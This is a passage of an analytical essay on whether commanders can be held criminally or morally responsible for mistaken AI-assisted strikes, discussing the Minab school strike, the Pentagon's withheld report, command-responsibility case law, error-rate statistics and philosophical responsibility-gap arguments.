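The UN report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would require. Just Security's analysis, written when only preliminary findings were available, was more cautious. According to it, a mistake caused by an old database entry would fall well short of an intentional attack on civilians, and commanders were unlikely to be liable under the international rules on command responsibility unless someone had specifically warned them that the label was wrong. CNN has since reported warnings about the age of the data, but they did not identify the school.

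### The fight over the report

Members of Congress have tried several ways to obtain the Pentagon's findings. In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the findings (Associated Press, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded them again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth in October about civilian deaths in Iran, including those at the school.

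That month, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times. The article adds that nobody had made a final decision on timing. Publicly, the Pentagon said the investigation was still under way. On 20 October the journalist Aaron Rupar posted an exchange in which a reporter asked Hegseth what he had to say to the families. Hegseth replied that there was still an investigation and "when it's time to release it, we will" (Rupar, 2026).

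The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. But the 30 days do not begin as long as the Pentagon calls the investigation ongoing, and officials told Bloomberg that the report had been almost complete for months. A fixed calendar date would be harder to avoid. The Senate's draft also sought to compel the release of the Minab report and other civilian-harm investigations. In October, negotiators were still working on a final text.

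An inquiry into another attack from the same week of the war has moved faster. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. By mid-November the Army had briefed at least three of their families in person on its investigation, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to prevent the deaths, which is easier to tell families than a finding that blames its own side. It has not published that report either, and some relatives complained of a lack of accountability.

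The midterms passed without the report's release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic, said the causes of the strike had still not been given. By early December, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published the report and no public account of anyone being disciplined.

Congress has come closest to holding a named person to account. On 10 November the House voted down Republican Thomas Massie's attempt to impeach Hegseth. The resolution mostly concerned the war in Iran but also cited the cuts to civilian-harm staff before the school strike, according to The Korea Times' *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and could try again. Their committee chairs could also subpoena the report.

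## Can a commander be convicted for a strike he never examined?

Since at least 1945, courts have convicted commanders of crimes they never saw, so failing to examine a strike does not by itself protect a commander. He is usually protected if the people under him made an honest mistake. The law of war crimes punishes people who attack civilians on purpose and, in some courts, people who knowingly take reckless risks with civilian lives. In the hypothetical case, everyone involved believed the hospital was a military building.

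A prosecutor could charge the commander with committing the crime himself, by launching or ordering the attack, or could rely on command responsibility, under which he answers for failing to prevent or punish crimes by his forces. Both routes are untested in such cases. The legal researcher Marta Bo wrote in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet prosecuted a war crime involving an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Even with a strong case, finding a court with the power to hear it would be a separate difficulty.

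### Attacking civilians on purpose

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, lists war crimes in Article 8. Three of them might fit the strike on the hospital:

- intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects
- intentionally directing an attack against a hospital that is not a military objective
- intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage

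Under Article 30, the accused must have acted with intent and knowledge unless the statute says otherwise. He intends a result if he means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", and he knows a fact if he is aware of it. When the ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga in 2014, its judges took "will occur" to mean that the result was virtually certain. A commander who bombs a building he thinks may be a hospital is not virtually certain that he is killing patients.

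Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, is wider. Article 85 covers attacks that are made "wilfully" against civilians and cause death or serious injury. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) applied this wording to Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb troops besieging Sarajevo, and held in 2003 that "wilfully" includes recklessness but not negligence. A reckless commander sees a risk that he is attacking civilians and accepts it, while a negligent one fails to notice a risk he should have noticed. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though it supports many of its provisions, according to Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021). Israel has not ratified it either.

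The choice between these standards would decide many cases involving AI. In *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Bo (2022) expects people who work with such systems to take risks far more often than they aim at civilians, because the systems are hard to understand and the work is fast. A court could convict some of these people under the Protocol, but most would go free under the Rome Statute as the ICC currently reads it.

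Bo also finds that the lists of war crimes leave out some of what the law of war forbids. An indiscriminate attack strikes military targets and civilians without distinction, for instance because nobody aimed it at a specific military target. Neither treaty makes this a war crime in its own right unless the expected civilian harm is excessive. Judges at the ICTY and the ICC have responded by treating some indiscriminate attacks as attacks on civilians. But someone who fires without taking proper aim is usually risking civilian harm, and Bo doubts that this is the same crime as trying to hit civilians. The hospital strike is also hard to classify as indiscriminate, because the force aimed accurately at one particular building and was wrong about what the building was. The UN mission nevertheless called the school strike in Minab an indiscriminate attack.

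For the hospital case, the most important omission is that neither treaty makes it a crime to fail to do everything feasible to verify a target, although that failure breaches the Protocol. A prosecutor could establish a violation of the law of war by proving that nobody had checked the database since before the war. To convict anyone, the prosecutor would still have to show what that person knew about the people in the building or intended toward them.

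It is also unclear whether a supervisor can be convicted for failing to halt a swarm, because the treaties describe war crimes as acts, such as "directing" or "launching" an attack. Under most national criminal laws, failing to act can be a crime if the person had a duty to prevent the harm. The Rome Statute's drafters deleted a general provision on such failures, and scholars disagree about what the deletion means. Even where failing to act can be a crime, the supervisor must have been able to do what the law expected of him. If he had 12 seconds per attack, as in the case of one person approving attacks by 100 small drones, his lawyers would argue that he was not able to.

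### How much must a commander know about his troops?

Command responsibility does not require the commander to have taken any part in the attack. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove four things about a military commander:

1. Forces under his effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. He knew, or owing to the circumstances at the time should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
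3. He failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.
4. The crime resulted from his failure to exercise proper control.

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to make sure that their troops know the rules, to prevent breaches, and to report or punish those that happen. Under Article 86, a superior is liable if he knew of a subordinate's breach, or had information that should have enabled him to conclude that one was happening or would happen, and did not take all feasible measures against it.

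The legal standard for how much a commander must have known has changed several times. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine to the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while they massacred civilians in 1944 and 1945. Prosecutors charged him with failing to control his troops but did not allege that he had ordered the killings or known of them. His lawyers replied that American attacks had wrecked his communications. A US military commission convicted him in December 1945. It held that a commander may be criminally liable when murder and rape are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. The US Supreme Court let the verdict stand, over two dissents, and the army hanged him. Lawyers still argue about whether the commission thought he must have known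 of the crimes or convicted him regardless of whether he did.

The ICTY's Čelebići case concerned a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed, tortured and raped detainees in 1992. The trial judges held in 1998 that a superior can be convicted only if he had effective control, which means the actual ability to prevent or punish the crimes, whatever his formal rank. On appeal in 2001, the judges added that he must have had information available that put him on notice. This information could be general. A report that some of his soldiers were violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission, might be enough. He did not need to have read the report, provided that it was available to him.

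A commander could not escape liability for a strike by leaving alerts unopened in a system he had access to. Knowing only that his officers were approving targets in 20 seconds might be like knowing only that his soldiers had been drinking. In either case he would not know who the victim would be, but he would have a reason to step in.

In 2004 the tribunal's appeal judges reinforced this standard in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, who had commanded Bosnian Croat forces. The trial judges had taken "had reason to know" to mean "should have known". The appeal judges rejected that reading and ruled out liability for mere negligence, but they left room to convict a commander who deliberately avoids finding out. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* concludes that a commander's knowledge of what an autonomous system could do would not have been enough for the ICTY.

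That paper supports its conclusion with the judges' remark that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". But the remark comes from the part of the judgment about ordering crimes, the first of the two routes, where the judges required awareness of the "substantial likelihood" that someone would commit a crime in carrying out the order. Prosecutors could try to use this standard against a commander who orders a fast campaign with a bad database, if they could show that the likely result was a crime and not just a mistake.

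Article 28 of the Rome Statute uses the phrase "should have known", which the appeal judges in Blaškić had refused to read into their own tribunal's rules. In 2009, early in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges took the phrase to mean that commanders have an active duty to find out what their troops are doing. Bemba, a Congolese politician, had sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, where it murdered, raped and looted. In 2016 he became the first person the ICC convicted through command responsibility, and he was sentenced to 18 years in prison.

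The appeal judges acquitted him in 2018, by three votes to two. They found that the conviction had gone beyond the charges, and that the trial judges had misjudged whether he took all necessary and reasonable measures, partly because they paid too little attention to the difficulties of a remote commander whose troops were in a foreign country, where he had limited power to investigate. The majority also said that a commander need not take every possible measure, and may choose the one that least disrupts his operations, as long as it can reasonably be expected to work.

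A general who directs an air campaign from another continent would surely cite the Bemba case. But Bemba's distance made it hard to investigate crimes on the ground, while the general's headquarters holds the target folders, approvals and alerts, and he can take a whole category of targets off the list with one order. The passage about disruption may help him more. He could argue that pausing all strikes on fixed sites would have disrupted the campaign too much, so he chose random checks instead. A court would then have to decide whether he could reasonably have expected random checks to work.

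### If he knew nothing

Suppose the commander did not know that the hospital existed and had no reason to distrust the database. He did not intend to attack a hospital or know that he was attacking one, so he lacked the mens rea for the Rome Statute's crimes of directing an attack. The charge of a disproportionate attack also fails, because he expected the strike to kill soldiers and could not have known that it would kill patients. Nor was he reckless, because he did not knowingly accept a risk.

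Scharf and Bazzy suggest that such a case depends on whether relying on the software was a reasonable mistake of fact. The Rome Statute is more favourable to the commander. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the mental element of the crime, and the article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. If the judges believe that he mistook the hospital for a barracks, he has a defence even if the belief was foolish, although the more foolish it was, the less likely they are to believe he held it.

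A case based on command responsibility fails on the first element of Article 28, because the commander's forces did not commit a crime. The approving officer and the pilot both thought the target was a barracks. The "should have known" standard covers a careless commander, and perhaps he should have asked how old the records were. But his negligence is enough only when someone under him has committed a war crime with the full mens rea that the crime requires.

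The machine cannot be convicted in the commander's place, because only individuals, not robots, can commit war crimes, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute. Delegates at UN talks on autonomous weapons largely agree that legal responsibility stays with humans. The law blog Rethinking SLIC adds that a weapon cannot form intent, so the elements of a crime may be impossible to establish.

Having a human sign off on each strike doesn't solve the problem. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes a gap in which no human has the necessary mens rea, whether an algorithm carries out the attack or a human relies on an algorithm. Investigators can use the signature to identify whom to question, but that person's honest answer will usually clear them of a war crime.

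Article 86 of Additional Protocol I refers to a subordinate's "breach" and a superior's "penal or disciplinary responsibility, as the case may be". An officer who skips a feasible check breaches the Protocol even if he commits no crime. A country that has ratified the treaty could therefore discipline a commander who had information about such breaches and let them continue, but a court would still need to find a crime to convict him as a war criminal.

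In *War Torts*, Rebecca Crootof treats a case as easy when a commander orders the misuse of an autonomous weapon, or learns of a coming war crime and does nothing. She considers it hard when nobody acts intentionally or recklessly but the weapon still seriously violates the law. A commander who knew nothing falls into the hard category, and he is clearly not guilty under existing criminal law.

### If he ignored a warning

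The effect of a warning depends on what it said. Suppose a message told the commander that the building was a working hospital. If he believed it and attacked anyway, he is guilty under either treaty even though he never opened the folder, unless the building had lost its protection because the enemy was using it to fight. A judge could use the message's source and detail, and what the commander did next, to infer that he believed it.

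The treaties lead to different results if he thought the message was probably wrong and attacked without checking. He saw a risk of killing patients and accepted it, which the ICTY called recklessness. At the ICC, his lawyers would argue that he was never virtually certain patients would be killed, and they would probably win on the current reading of Article 30.

The prosecution's case is weaker when the warning is vaguer. The alerts before the Minab strike reportedly identified records as years old without naming the school. Most old records of military sites may still be correct, so a commander who bypasses such an alert isn't obviously accepting a serious risk at any one building. The case would be stronger if he knew that earlier strikes had gone wrong for the same reason, or that checking a fresh satellite image would have taken ten minutes.

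The warning may instead have gone to an approving officer, with the commander knowing only that his officers routinely dismissed such messages. This is the clearest basis for convicting a commander for a strike he never examined. Under the ICTY's standard, an officer who sees a message about a hospital, realises that it may be true and approves the strike has recklessly attacked civilians. The commander can be liable for failing to prevent that crime. The prosecution would need to show only that he had information putting him on notice of what his officers were doing, and that he had the power to stop them but did not use it. It would not need to show that he knew about the hospital.

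At the ICC, the same case could fail because of the officer's state of mind. Under the statute, a careless commander can be guilty, but only if the officer beneath him acted with intent and knowledge. If the officer was only reckless, the commander may be acquitted even if he should have known what was going on.

### If he knew the error rate

Now suppose that tests had shown the commander how often the software was wrong, without showing where. If *e* is the error rate, *n* the number of strikes, and one mistake doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For a campaign of 10,000 strikes, the figures are:

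| Error rate | Wrongful strikes to expect | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | over 99.9% |

At an error rate of one in 100, the commander is virtually certain that his campaign will hit something that is not a military target, but he does not know which strikes will do so. For any particular strike, including the one on the hospital, he can be 99 percent confident that the target is lawful.

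Article 8 is about attacks, so the argument depends on what counts as the attack. If each strike is a separate attack, a commander who knows only the error rate is far from virtually certain that a particular strike will kill civilians. A prosecutor could instead call the whole campaign one attack, and then the commander did know that civilians would die. But that would make the rest of the case harder to prove. The prosecutor would have to show either that the commander directed the campaign against civilians, when 99 percent of the targets were military, or that the commander knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the advantage of 9,900 lawful strikes.

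Error rates must sometimes count, because otherwise a commander could use software that was wrong nine times in ten and say he had hoped each target was a military one. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* asks whether a weapon becomes inherently indiscriminate at an error rate of 50 percent or only at 70 percent, and finds no agreement among states. At some error rate, a commander who uses the weapon is no longer really aiming at military targets.

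Recklessness is a better test for these cases because it does not require certainty about the particular strike. It also depends on whether the commander had a good enough reason to run the risk. A chance of one in 10,000 that a building is civilian may be the best any careful force can achieve. The error rate of about one in ten that the Israeli army reportedly accepted for Lavender's lists would be much harder to defend. If a court applied the ICTY's standard and believed the officers who described that practice, the people who approved it would be at greater risk of conviction than the man who spent 20 seconds on each name, because they knew the rate and could have ordered a better check.

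The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, a summary of Bo's 2021 article, says that in most cases where humans and machines work together, even lower standards of intent would not be met. One reason is that working with such a system changes what people notice, and a person has to perceive a risk before he can accept it. That seems right for an officer who sees only a name and a score, but it applies less well to a senior commander whose staff have told him the error rate.

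The ICTY came close to judging an error rate in the case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose artillery shelled Serb-held towns in August 1995. The trial judges treated shells that fell within 200 metres of a known military target as aimed at it. They took shells that fell further away as evidence of unlawful attacks, and convicted him in 2011. In 2012, all five appeal judges found that the evidence did not justify the 200-metre figure, and they acquitted him by three votes to two. A court would need to know how many mistakes a careful force would have made before it could infer recklessness from a number of mistaken AI-assisted strikes, and the military would hold most of that evidence.

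### Is there a gap at all?

James Kraska, who teaches law at the US Naval War College, says AI creates no accountability gap because the commander is directly and individually accountable for every weapon and method his forces use. The commander answers to military superiors and civilian leaders, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions, including through the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal code of the US armed forces.

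Kraska is persuasive about who must answer for the campaign. The Israeli army reprimanded a general on this basis, citing his "overall responsibility" for the World Central Kitchen strike. An American military court could also convict a commander of dereliction of duty for neglecting to set up checks, without finding that anyone under him had committed a war crime. But that conviction would carry much lighter penalties than one for unlawfully killing patients. His superiors would also have to bring charges, and they may have demanded the pace that made the neglect likely. Kraska therefore shows only that superiors can always hold a commander accountable if they want to.

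Bo thinks the gap is real and that courts and governments should not accept it. In *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, she expects prosecutors to shift their focus from people who directly attack civilians to those who fail to supervise, and from intent to the risks a person could have foreseen. She cites the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a fatal strike can blame someone else. The commander trusted the intelligence, and the analyst thought the commander had pushed for an unrealistic estimate of casualties.

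Bo's proposal would cover a commander who accepted a high error rate or went ahead despite a warning about old records. It would not cover one who had no reason to foresee the mistake, and it probably shouldn't. Bo also sees a danger in going too far, noting that aviation investigators have sometimes blamed pilots for failures of automated systems they hardly controlled. A court could do the same to officers who approve strikes if it punished them for foreseeable risk without asking who had set the level of risk.

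Heller, who advises the ICC prosecutor on war crimes, argues that war fought by humans already leaves gaps in accountability. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Bo quotes him as saying that gaps created by autonomous weapons matter only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". Heller expects them to be smaller because he thinks the weapons will make fewer mistakes.

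Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, says that this is a prediction and that he would change his mind if it failed. A state that wants to use such a weapon must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same situation. He concedes that autonomous weapons may take decades to meet this standard in close fighting in dense cities, or may never meet it.

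As Heller points out, honest mistakes went unpunished long before AI, as with the strike on the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad. But a lower error rate doesn't necessarily shrink the accountability gap, because AI can also increase the number of strikes. Suppose a force without AI hits 1,000 targets and gets 2 percent wrong, while the same force with AI hits 10,000 and gets 1 percent wrong. The number of mistaken strikes rises from 20 to 100. Heller could answer that the extra strikes might end the war sooner or replace cruder attacks. That would need evidence, and Bo points out that there are few statistics on how often humans choose the wrong target.

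The comparison with a single soldier also leaves out the evidence most useful to a prosecutor, a written record that someone approved a known error rate. Nobody decides in advance how often a frightened soldier will mistake a car for a tank, but somebody can measure how often software does. An AI-assisted campaign could therefore leave better evidence of recklessness than an ordinary firefight does, if the force measures its errors and keeps the results.

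### Could a court treat the machine as a subordinate?

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to close the gap by adapting existing law. They would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" and apply a commander's three traditional duties to them. The commander would have to train the system, which means making sure it was designed and tested to comply with the law. He would have to monitor it and be able to stop it. After a violation, he would have to discipline a human being, because nobody can punish software. He would be liable if he failed in these duties and should have known that the system would attack civilians.

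This is a sensible description of what a good commander does, but as a legal theory it treats the software as a subordinate without showing that the subordinate committed a crime. If software classifies a hospital as a barracks and an officer believes it, neither has criminal intent. To convict the commander, judges would have to drop the requirement of an underlying crime with its own mens rea, or pretend that the machine had mens rea. Article 22 of the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy and requires them to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. Defence lawyers would argue that the same principle rules out inventing a new kind of subordinate. Parliaments or treaty-makers could change the law, but Scharf and Bazzy ask judges to do it.

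They would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of the system, since all of them shape what it does. Under Čelebići, a superior must have the actual ability to prevent or punish the crimes. A programmer who wrote the classification software two years before a strike may have no power to stop it and may not know about it. Calling him a commander would also bring back the problem of many hands.

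Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal, based on the Katanga case, is to convict people as accessories to a "digital co-perpetrator". The ICC convicted Katanga of helping a group that attacked the village of Bogoro, although it did not find that he had carried out the crimes himself. Scharf and Bazzy compare his supply of weapons with a commander's decision to use software that he knows to be risky. But the rule in that case, Article 25(3)(d), applies to a group acting with a common criminal purpose, and Katanga knew that the group intended to commit crimes against the villagers. The officers and analysts in the hospital case share a purpose, but it is to bomb military targets. The Katanga judgment also contains the strict reading of Article 30 that makes recklessness hard to punish.

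Scharf and Bazzy reject a more drastic solution, strict liability, which would convict the commander without any proof of fault. The lawyers Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake have argued for it by analogy with joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine under which the ICTY convicted members of a criminal group for further crimes that were a foreseeable result of their plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine required some fault, and that a UN-backed court in Cambodia refused to apply its widest form. Strict liability would ensure that someone could be convicted for the hospital strike, but it would give commanders no legal reason to check the database, because one who had spent a week checking it would be treated the same as one who had ignored every alert.

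Courts may not need to treat software as a subordinate in the cases where a conviction is most likely. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), writing about autonomous cyber weapons, point out that these weapons are not independent of humans, because people program them, deploy them and can supervise them. In a campaign where humans sign off on the strikes, the commander has human subordinates, and some of them may have approved targets they suspected were civilian. If a prosecutor can prove that they did, and that the commander knew how they were working, the existing doctrine of command responsibility can be used in any court that accepts recklessness as a sufficient mental state.

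## Is anyone to blame for a strike that nobody foresaw?

Someone is usually to blame for the risk, though not for the particular deaths. A commander who orders 10,000 strikes may never have heard of a hospital that one of them hits. But if he knows how often his force makes mistakes, he can predict fairly closely how many it will make. He deserves blame for accepting that risk if he could reasonably have reduced it. If he could not, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but he still owes the victims' families an explanation.

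Philosophers do not have to use the courts' definitions of intent and recklessness, so they can blame a commander whom no court could convict. But most of their debate concerns a different case, in which a machine does something its users did not expect.

### Machines that surprise their users

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer's manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine doesn't behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. Both rules assume that people are responsible only for what they control. For Matthias, having control means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

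A machine that learns while it works doesn't fit these rules. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adjusts itself to the flow of passengers in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed. Such systems learn by trial and error, so their designers have to let them make mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over these machines to answer for everything they do. Society must either give them up, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

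In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, and asks whom to try for the crime. The programmers may have warned buyers that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, or it may have learned to make choices they could not predict. Sparrow compares the programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. The commander accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold him responsible for a choice the machine made. Trying the machine would be pointless, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer.

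Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. He argues that someone must be able to answer for each death in war, because otherwise we treat our enemies "like vermin". He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that wars will always include some accidents for which nobody can answer.

Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, thinks the argument is confused because it requires a machine independent enough to relieve humans of responsibility, but not independent enough to bear any itself. Sparrow answers that child soldiers are already in that position. They make decisions that their commanders do not control, yet they are too young to be fully responsible for them.

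Nobody has to settle that dispute to judge the strike on the hospital, because the software there made no surprising choice.

### Why volume is a different problem

In the hospital case, the software classifies the building as military because the record it reads describes a barracks. It would give the same answer whenever it was given that record. A commander using clerks and a card index would make the same mistake if the card was wrong and he had no time to check it. The argument from volume would therefore hold even for a completely predictable system, because it concerns what the commander can know. Matthias and Sparrow worry instead about what the machine might do.

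The remedies differ too. Better testing could make a learning weapon more predictable, but the commander would still not have time to review thousands of strikes. More reviewers would help with that, though they could not tell him how the weapon will behave next month.

Sparrow's reasoning counts against the idea that volume alone creates a responsibility gap. If a weapon's only fault is that it sometimes kills the wrong people, he says, using it is like firing long-range artillery. The officer accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and he remains responsible for the decision to fire. Predictable software with a known error rate seems to fit this comparison. But an artillery officer knows roughly how widely his shells scatter, and the commander has similar knowledge only if somebody has measured how often his database is wrong.

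Sparrow also saw that human approval might not solve the problem. He describes a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to label other aircraft as friendly or hostile, and asks whether the pilot is responsible if the label is wrong. The officer who approves the strike on the hospital is in much the same position.

Matthias doubts that human checking can help at all. He discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, and points out that if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the software. This is less true of targeting, because finding a target in thousands of satellite images takes far longer than checking one the software has found. A force could save a great deal of work and still employ the 14 reviewers needed to spend ten minutes on each target.

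### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organisation. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted knowingly and freely.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, uses these tests to reject several common excuses, including "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse worked for one officer, each of his colleagues could use it too, and nobody would be responsible. So the officer who approved the strike on the hospital cannot escape responsibility by showing that anyone else on his shift would have approved it.

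Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely. Perhaps nobody caused "the hospital disaster" alone, but one person may have failed to add the hospital to the no-strike list, and another may have decided that nobody needed to compare old records with new images. Each can answer for their own failure.

Thompson argues that an executive cannot excuse himself by saying he did not foresee a particular subordinate's specific mistake if he should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because his staff had strong incentives to finish quickly. If Thompson is right, premise 1 is too strict in saying that a person answers for a strike only if he could have known what was wrong with it. The commander would answer for the strike on the hospital, even if he did not know about the hospital, because he should have known that hurried people working from old records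 would probably hit something like it.

The official commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to blame individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson (2014) objects in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that this weakened its proposals. The commission found that information "was not shared" but did not name the people who should have shared it, so a reformer could not tell whose job to change.

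Thompson concedes that even after investigators have blamed everyone who deserves it, the harm may exceed what those people's faults add up to. An analyst who forgets to update a record makes a small mistake, but a hospital full of people may die because of it. Some of that harm may be nobody's fault, but this is a much smaller gap in responsibility than the one in the original argument, in which nobody answers for anything.

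### Ten mistakes in 10,000 strikes

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the commander should expect ten wrongful strikes in 10,000, and at least one is almost certain. If the errors are independent, the total would fall between 5 and 15 in more than nine out of ten such campaigns. The commander can therefore forecast the number of wrongful strikes well enough to plan for it, even without knowing which strikes will be wrong.

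People with different jobs in the same campaign face very different odds, as the table shows for a force in which 50 officers share the approvals equally.

| What the person is responsible for | Strikes | Chance of at least one mistake at 0.1% | Chance of at least one mistake at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single strike | 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| One officer's share of the campaign | 200 | 18% | 2% |
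| One day of the campaign | 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| The whole campaign | 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Even at the higher rate, each officer has an 82 percent chance of never approving a wrongful strike, so he can honestly believe that his own targets are probably all lawful. About nine of the 50 officers will approve at least one wrongful strike, and they may have worked just as carefully as the other 41.

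The commander of a large campaign cannot believe that every strike will be right. He knows less than his officers about any particular strike, but he is in the best position to foresee the campaign's overall results. As the number of strikes grows, he knows less about each one but can be more certain that some are wrong, so he has more excuse for any single strike and less for the campaign as a whole.

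Real mistakes often share a cause, such as a batch of old images. If wrongful strikes always came in groups of ten, the commander should still expect ten on average at the higher rate, but the chance of at least one would fall from near certainty to 63 percent. If any did occur, there would be at least ten. Investigators would also have one fault to find for each group instead of ten.

All of this assumes that the commander knows the error rate. To be 95 percent confident that it is no higher than 0.1 percent, testers would have to check about 3,000 randomly chosen targets and find no mistakes. For 0.01 percent they would need about 30,000, which is three times the size of the campaign. The Israeli army's sample of several hundred names was large enough to show that about one in ten was wrong, but too small to establish a rate as low as 0.1 percent. A commander who says that his software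 is wrong only once in 10,000 times is therefore probably guessing. If he never had anyone measure the rate, not knowing it is a poor excuse, because on Thompson's account ignorance does not excuse people who negligently remain ignorant.

### The deaths or the risk?

Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind in a footnote. He writes that knowing 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors, and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He is right that an error rate cannot explain why this particular hospital was destroyed. But somebody chose to go ahead with the strikes at that error rate, and we can ask whether that choice was justified.

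Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, explains how a commander can be responsible for a risk. He says that a person controls an outcome if there is an order he can give that meets two conditions:

- If he gives the order, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations.
- If he does not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of them.

A commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon may not determine whether a particular bombing happens, because the weapon might have selected another target. But he does determine whether people face the risk, since they face it only if he sends the weapon. Himmelreich thinks this is enough to make the commander at least partly responsible. The argument covers only commanders who really could have kept the weapon back.

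The hospital case fits this definition even better than Himmelreich's own example. The database lists the building as a barracks, so an order to attack everything on the list would destroy it every time, and without the order it would survive. The commander therefore controls even this particular strike. But he lacks knowledge, a separate condition for responsibility that Himmelreich deliberately leaves aside. He can get part of that knowledge from the error rate, which shows how much danger he is creating but not who is in danger.

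Suppose two commanders run identical campaigns with an error rate of 0.01 percent. One destroys a hospital, while the other hits nothing unlawful, an outcome that had a 37 percent chance. If commanders are responsible only for the risk they take, these two seem to deserve the same blame, since they took the same risk for the same reasons. Most people would nevertheless judge the first commander more harshly. Philosophers call this conflict the problem of moral luck.

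Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, offers a way to separate the two judgements. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver kills a child through bad luck. The driver has done nothing wrong, but it would be callous of him to say that the death has nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an acknowledgement of his part in it. Both commanders may likewise deserve equal blame for the risk, but only the one who caused deaths must answer to the families.

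Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this as a genuine form of moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people answer only for what reflects their judgement, so he would excuse the driver, but he might not excuse the commander. In his view, a harm reflects someone's judgement if they would still stand by their reasons afterwards, or if they have grounds to decide differently next time. A commander who accepted an error rate in advance will meet one of these conditions.

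Kiener's view could also leave the families with too many people to ask. He thinks AI makes an abundance of people responsible, including engineers, testers, regulators and users, and he accepts that this is hard to handle in practice. "I did my best" may be a sufficient answer from a lorry driver, but families who heard it from an analyst, an engineer, an officer and a general might reasonably feel that nobody had answered them.

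### Blame for earlier choices

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him for the crash because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing. Someone who could not have avoided a harm when it happened can still be to blame for an earlier choice that made it likely.

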